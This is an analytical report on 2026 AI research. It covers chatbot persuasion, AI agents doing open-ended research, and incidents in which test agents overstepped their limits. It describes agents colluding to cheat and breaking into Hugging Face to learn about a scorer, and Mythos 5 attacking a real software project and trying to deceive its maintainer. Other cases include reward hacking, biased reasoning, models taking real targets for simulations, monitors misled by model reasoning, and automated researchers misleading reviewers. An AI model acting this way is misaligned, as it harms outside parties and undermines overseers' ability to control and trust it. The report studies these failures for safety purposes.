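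The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

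Machines therefore match the best human debaters when held to the same pace and exceed them when allowed to go faster. The source of this advantage makes no difference to the argument that superior machines would take control, since a machine trying to persuade somebody would have no reason to slow down. It matters more for judging social understanding, because someone who makes 37 claims needs less insight into the listener than someone who picks the one argument that will work. The researchers also chose the strategy, instructing the models to provide information or, in the last experiment, to describe what a donation achieves. However, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, so it did not succeed by ignoring the people it was trying to persuade.

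The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Friends, colleagues or experienced negotiators might be more persuasive than canvassers and debaters. One conversation with a machine seems unlikely to change somebody's politics permanently, but many people talk to chatbots every week.

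### Judgement in open-ended research

Research tests holistic judgement because no rule decides which idea is worth pursuing, what would count as enough evidence, or when to give up. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing from Anthropic for each question, plus access to graphics processors for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

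The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both of the agents' papers outright, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work, which one author called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also forgot instructions as the days passed, and each submitted a paper longer than the conference allows.

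The agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but it listed them beside numerous minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting, and never started again with a different approach. They lacked a sense of which fault mattered most, and that sense is close to the core of holistic thinking.

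The study is small and imperfect. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that several of them are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. The original authors had taken months, and no human team attempted the same task in six days. Such a comparison would have made the result more convincing, although the agents' unspent budgets suggest that more time would not have helped them much. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it found better data but showed most of the same weaknesses. It also spent its entire $3,000 budget in little more than two days, whereas the earlier agents had spent too little.

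On this evidence, current agents are worse than good researchers at open-ended judgement. However, research skill is only an indirect measure of wisdom, and the tests of wise reasoning that Johnson and colleagues propose would be more direct.

### Whether reflection and social skill improve judgement

If self-reflection leads to better holistic judgement, a system should judge better when it reflects more. Kirgis and colleagues' pilot runs allow a rough comparison, because they used the same model and questions as the main runs but without extended reasoning. The literature reviews and the writing were much worse in the pilot runs, so longer reasoning did help. But the main failures of judgement were the same in both sets of runs, and the fifteen rounds of self-criticism did not fix them either. To benefit from noticing a fault, a system must also be able to tell whether to acknowledge it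 in a footnote or start again.

The evidence that reflection can change conduct is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and most of the improvement vanished when the researchers removed the related concepts from its workspace. This supports the hope that developers can train good habits of thought as well as good answers. But the trainers supplied the principles, so the experiment does not show that a model can work out for itself what matters in a situation.

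The case for social skill is weaker. None of these experiments compares the judgement of otherwise similar systems that differ in social ability. The models that out-persuaded champions followed a strategy researchers had chosen and gained their lead through speed and volume. Ringel Raveh and Tamir's idea that social life increases intelligence may still be right about agents that evolve together over a long time, but developers did not make these models that way.

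Any conclusion about these systems' judgement may also soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had scored 7.8 per cent in the Standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, and within weeks Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the same set-up. Judgement may improve more slowly than skill at games, because a system is told when it has won a game, whereas researchers may need months to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing.

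## Whether current systems overstep their limits and can be corrected

A system that can out-argue champions and solve very hard mathematics problems could do a lot of damage, but its abilities do not show how it would behave. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations without permission. In the same period, researchers published experiments in which training reduced deception, power-seeking and similar faults.

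### What the agents did

In a July 2026 test, OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but agents found ways to communicate, cooperated on cheating, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, hoping to find something useful. METR investigated why. Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. They had worked out the expected answers by cheating but believed the automated scorer would also check their methods, so they wanted to know how it worked.

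METR used AI systems to read the private reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined, and to classify their reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
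| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer in about 60 of the 100 cases, and to find solutions or other agents' work in about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The agents also misjudged the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its version of the scorer never checked how agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

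Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and METR saw none that concluded it was an intended part of the task. These findings contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to write to a real researcher because it thought the message would be manipulative. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

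The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in its own tests later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive the person responsible into approving it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

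Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 that it made, or about 21 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35. The remaining five models had no incidents in 44 runs, which is too few to clear them. Even if they overstepped 6.6 per cent of the time, the chance of 44 clean runs would be

0.934⁴⁴ ≈ 0.05.

### Power, a narrow task or a faulty set-up

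Faulty set-ups contributed. OpenAI's test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. AISI had allowed its agents to use the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise.

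Bad set-ups are not the whole explanation, because AISI found that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nor can the set-up explain why models behaved differently under similar conditions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the attack on the software project from a particular point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. If the other models were continuing a history that Mythos 5 had produced, these figures do not show how often those models would have reached that point themselves. The figures do suggest that something about Mythos 5 made the attack more likely.

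AISI's main explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its task. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish literally and ignores everything else the wisher cares about. OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in an unintended way. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this.

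In September Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems during what they had been told were simulated exercises. Anthropic found *recklessness*, meaning that a model kept trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm, and *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. It also searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

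Some of the behaviour at Hugging Face looks more like a pursuit of power. Two-thirds of the agents METR sampled were interested in access to shared systems, and OpenAI says some began seeking whatever might be useful to the group rather than what would help with their own tasks. Instrumental convergence predicts this, since broad access helps with almost any task. Other behaviour fits a pursuit of power less well. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded, and agents adopted goals from one another instead of guarding their own. The agents worked hard to fool the scorer but rarely seemed to care about hiding from people. The agent that had organised much of the cheating apparently lost interest in Hugging Face once nothing there seemed connected to its task, although its record ends soon afterwards. The motives are least clear in the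 following week, when agents gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover that period.

The evidence therefore suggests that the agents overstepped their limits because they were pursuing a narrow task, that poor set-ups made this worse, and that they sought access to other systems mainly as a means of finishing the task. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that tries to get round every obstacle may eventually treat human supervision as another obstacle, and it will do more damage as it becomes more capable, even if it never wants power for its own sake. Set-ups would also protect people less, because a more capable agent could find faults that the designers had missed. But developers can try to train away a tendency to persist whatever the consequences. If the agents had wanted power for its own sake, they would have had reason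 to behave well until they could get it, so good results after training would be much weaker evidence that the training had worked.

According to a summary on Anthropic's research blog, teams of AI agents find more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. Ringel Raveh and Tamir expected cooperation among agents to take machines past human ability, so the same process might also make machines harder to keep within limits.

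### How developers correct a model

Developers usually correct a model by training it further. They choose a fault they can measure, collect examples of better behaviour, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it behaves that way more often. To reduce sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, they can record the model's answer to a plain question, ask the question again with a user insisting on something false, and train the model to give its original answer anyway. They can also train the model on pairs of responses, making the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

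In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could devise such training themselves. They chose ten faults, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy, and tried to correct each one in a small open model.

1. Four agents surveyed the research on the fault.
2. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any result.
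3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour.
5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

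(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean across three to five tests, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score ∛(0.8 × 0.8 × 0) = 0. An agent therefore could not do well by fixing the fault in only one kind of test.

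The agents' methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. As a further check, Chen and colleagues ran simulated conversations, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones in nearly all of them. The strength of this evidence depends on the test. For power-seeking, for example, the unseen test was a new set of games from a collection the agents had already trained against, which is very different from giving an agent access to a company's computers.

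Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The conditions favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The 28 researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the ten faults, had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its result, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault. Picking the best of so many methods also favours lucky scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points too high on average.

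Correcting each of the ten faults also lowered scores on a test of following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. These methods still passed the check for lost abilities because it reliably detected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Losing some of this ability may be acceptable in exchange for honesty, but people steer a model partly by giving it instructions.

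In a trial closer to correcting more powerful systems, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This was a single trial, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

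Anthropic's work on its own models addresses overstepping more directly. The company makes an ordinary training task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with a few of these tasks and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable, but now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic started from a half-trained Mythos 5 that averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average fell to about 2.8 in a copy trained with a wider range of these tasks, but only to about 4.1 in the final Mythos 5.

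Anthropic also compared Mythos 5 with newer models in simulations. In one based on Mythos 5's worst incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In another, where the models could finish a coding task only by crossing a clear boundary, Mythos 5 crossed it in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. None of Anthropic's production models attacked Hugging Face in a simplified reconstruction of that incident, but a model that researchers had trained to be more willing to hack rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. Training can apparently make overstepping much more or much less likely, as steering requires.

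Developers can also train models on written principles, for instance by having a model judge or revise its own answers against them. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with ethical principles suggests that this can work, but biased reasoning can make it fail. In Anthropic's stress tests, models sometimes reinterpreted an explicit prohibition to allow an action it would otherwise have ruled out. Even a model that can recite a principle gets little guidance from it if the model can always find an exception.

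### When a model thinks it is in a test

In the worst of Anthropic's four incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. This is the reverse of the usual worry about testing, which is that a model will recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. In July Anthropic accepted the simulation explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that judgement in September. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise it as real. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

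Even that limit may not be reliable. Kumari reports that in AISI's follow-up study, Mythos 5 continued its attack after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. It often admitted that this could do harm.

All this makes simulations hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A rate of 30 per cent may therefore exaggerate how often they would harm real people. A rate of zero may be too low if a model behaved well because it inferred that it might be observed. Developers train models largely in simulated settings, so a model may learn to treat any doubtful situation as simulated, even when it is real.

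A model's reasoning can mislead its supervisors too. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about being in a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent.

### Developers as their own examiners

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card* describing how they tested it and what risks they believe it poses. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents, tentatively accepts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk from misalignment remains "low" for the model Anthropic released in November 2026. He disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a separate threshold for autonomy, and complains that such decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes".

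METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) is similarly mixed about earlier models. METR, which had access to extensive private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A low rating for catastrophic risk also does not show that a model stays within its limits, because a model may overstep them often and still be too weak to cause a catastrophe.

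Outside reviewers often have less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their findings. They had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that they could not easily have told if it was misleading them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate root causes as well, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it.

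Self-assessment has some value, since Anthropic published the failure of its own pre-release tests, its mistake in training Mythos 5 and the reversal of its July judgement, none of which flatters the company. But the tests missed the problem even though Anthropic had good reason to find it before someone else did, so honesty alone would not make its ratings reliable.

### From known faults to a superintelligence

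Every correction described here relied on someone recognising the fault. Chen and colleagues had tests for all ten of the faults they studied, and they caution that their results may not extend to research whose quality is hard to judge. If a new kind of failure appeared in a more capable system, their agents would have no test score to improve. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of aligning models that are smarter than people.

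A slightly weaker AI system can apparently help to align a stronger one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 5, which scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, corrected a model that scored 158. In another experiment, which Anthropic summarises on its blog, agents were better than human researchers at working out how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Each generation of systems could conceivably align the next, but every step would have to succeed, and people would be less and less able to check the later ones.

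Chen and colleagues confirmed that the automated researchers also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The cheating did not affect the methods that the study reported, but these agents were not trying very hard to escape detection. People would need to know that a superhuman researcher was honest before relying on it to make its successors honest.

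One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives largely because the agents wrote them down and made little effort to hide them from people. A more capable system might not write its motives down, and might try harder to hide them.

### What evidence would support each claim

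Incidents could make a takeover look much more likely, though they couldn't prove it inevitable. Overstepping would have to become more frequent or more serious as systems became more capable, across companies and training methods, and continue despite attempts to correct it. Systems would also have to gather power that their tasks didn't need, keep it after the tasks had ended, and resist attempts to take it back. The incidents of 2026 provide some of this evidence, especially unauthorised cooperation and access to systems far beyond the assigned task. But overstepping became rarer in Anthropic's newer models, at least in simulation, and several companies paused some of their work.

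To show that people can steer such systems reliably, developers would need low rates of overstepping on tests that outsiders chose and that a model could not distinguish from real use, and corrections that carried over to new settings. They would also need many tests. If a system completed 30,000 independent runs without an incident, one could be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate was below 1 in 10,000, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a system that carried out a million tasks a day would still overstep about a hundred times a day. People might tolerate that while someone can reject harmful code, but not if a single incident could cause irreversible harm.

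Even a very long record of good behaviour could not fully establish how a superintelligence would behave, because it would have opportunities that no earlier system had. Developers would need to understand why a system behaves well and use that understanding to predict how each more capable model will behave before they test it. Anthropic has not identified a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its tests did not predict the incidents.
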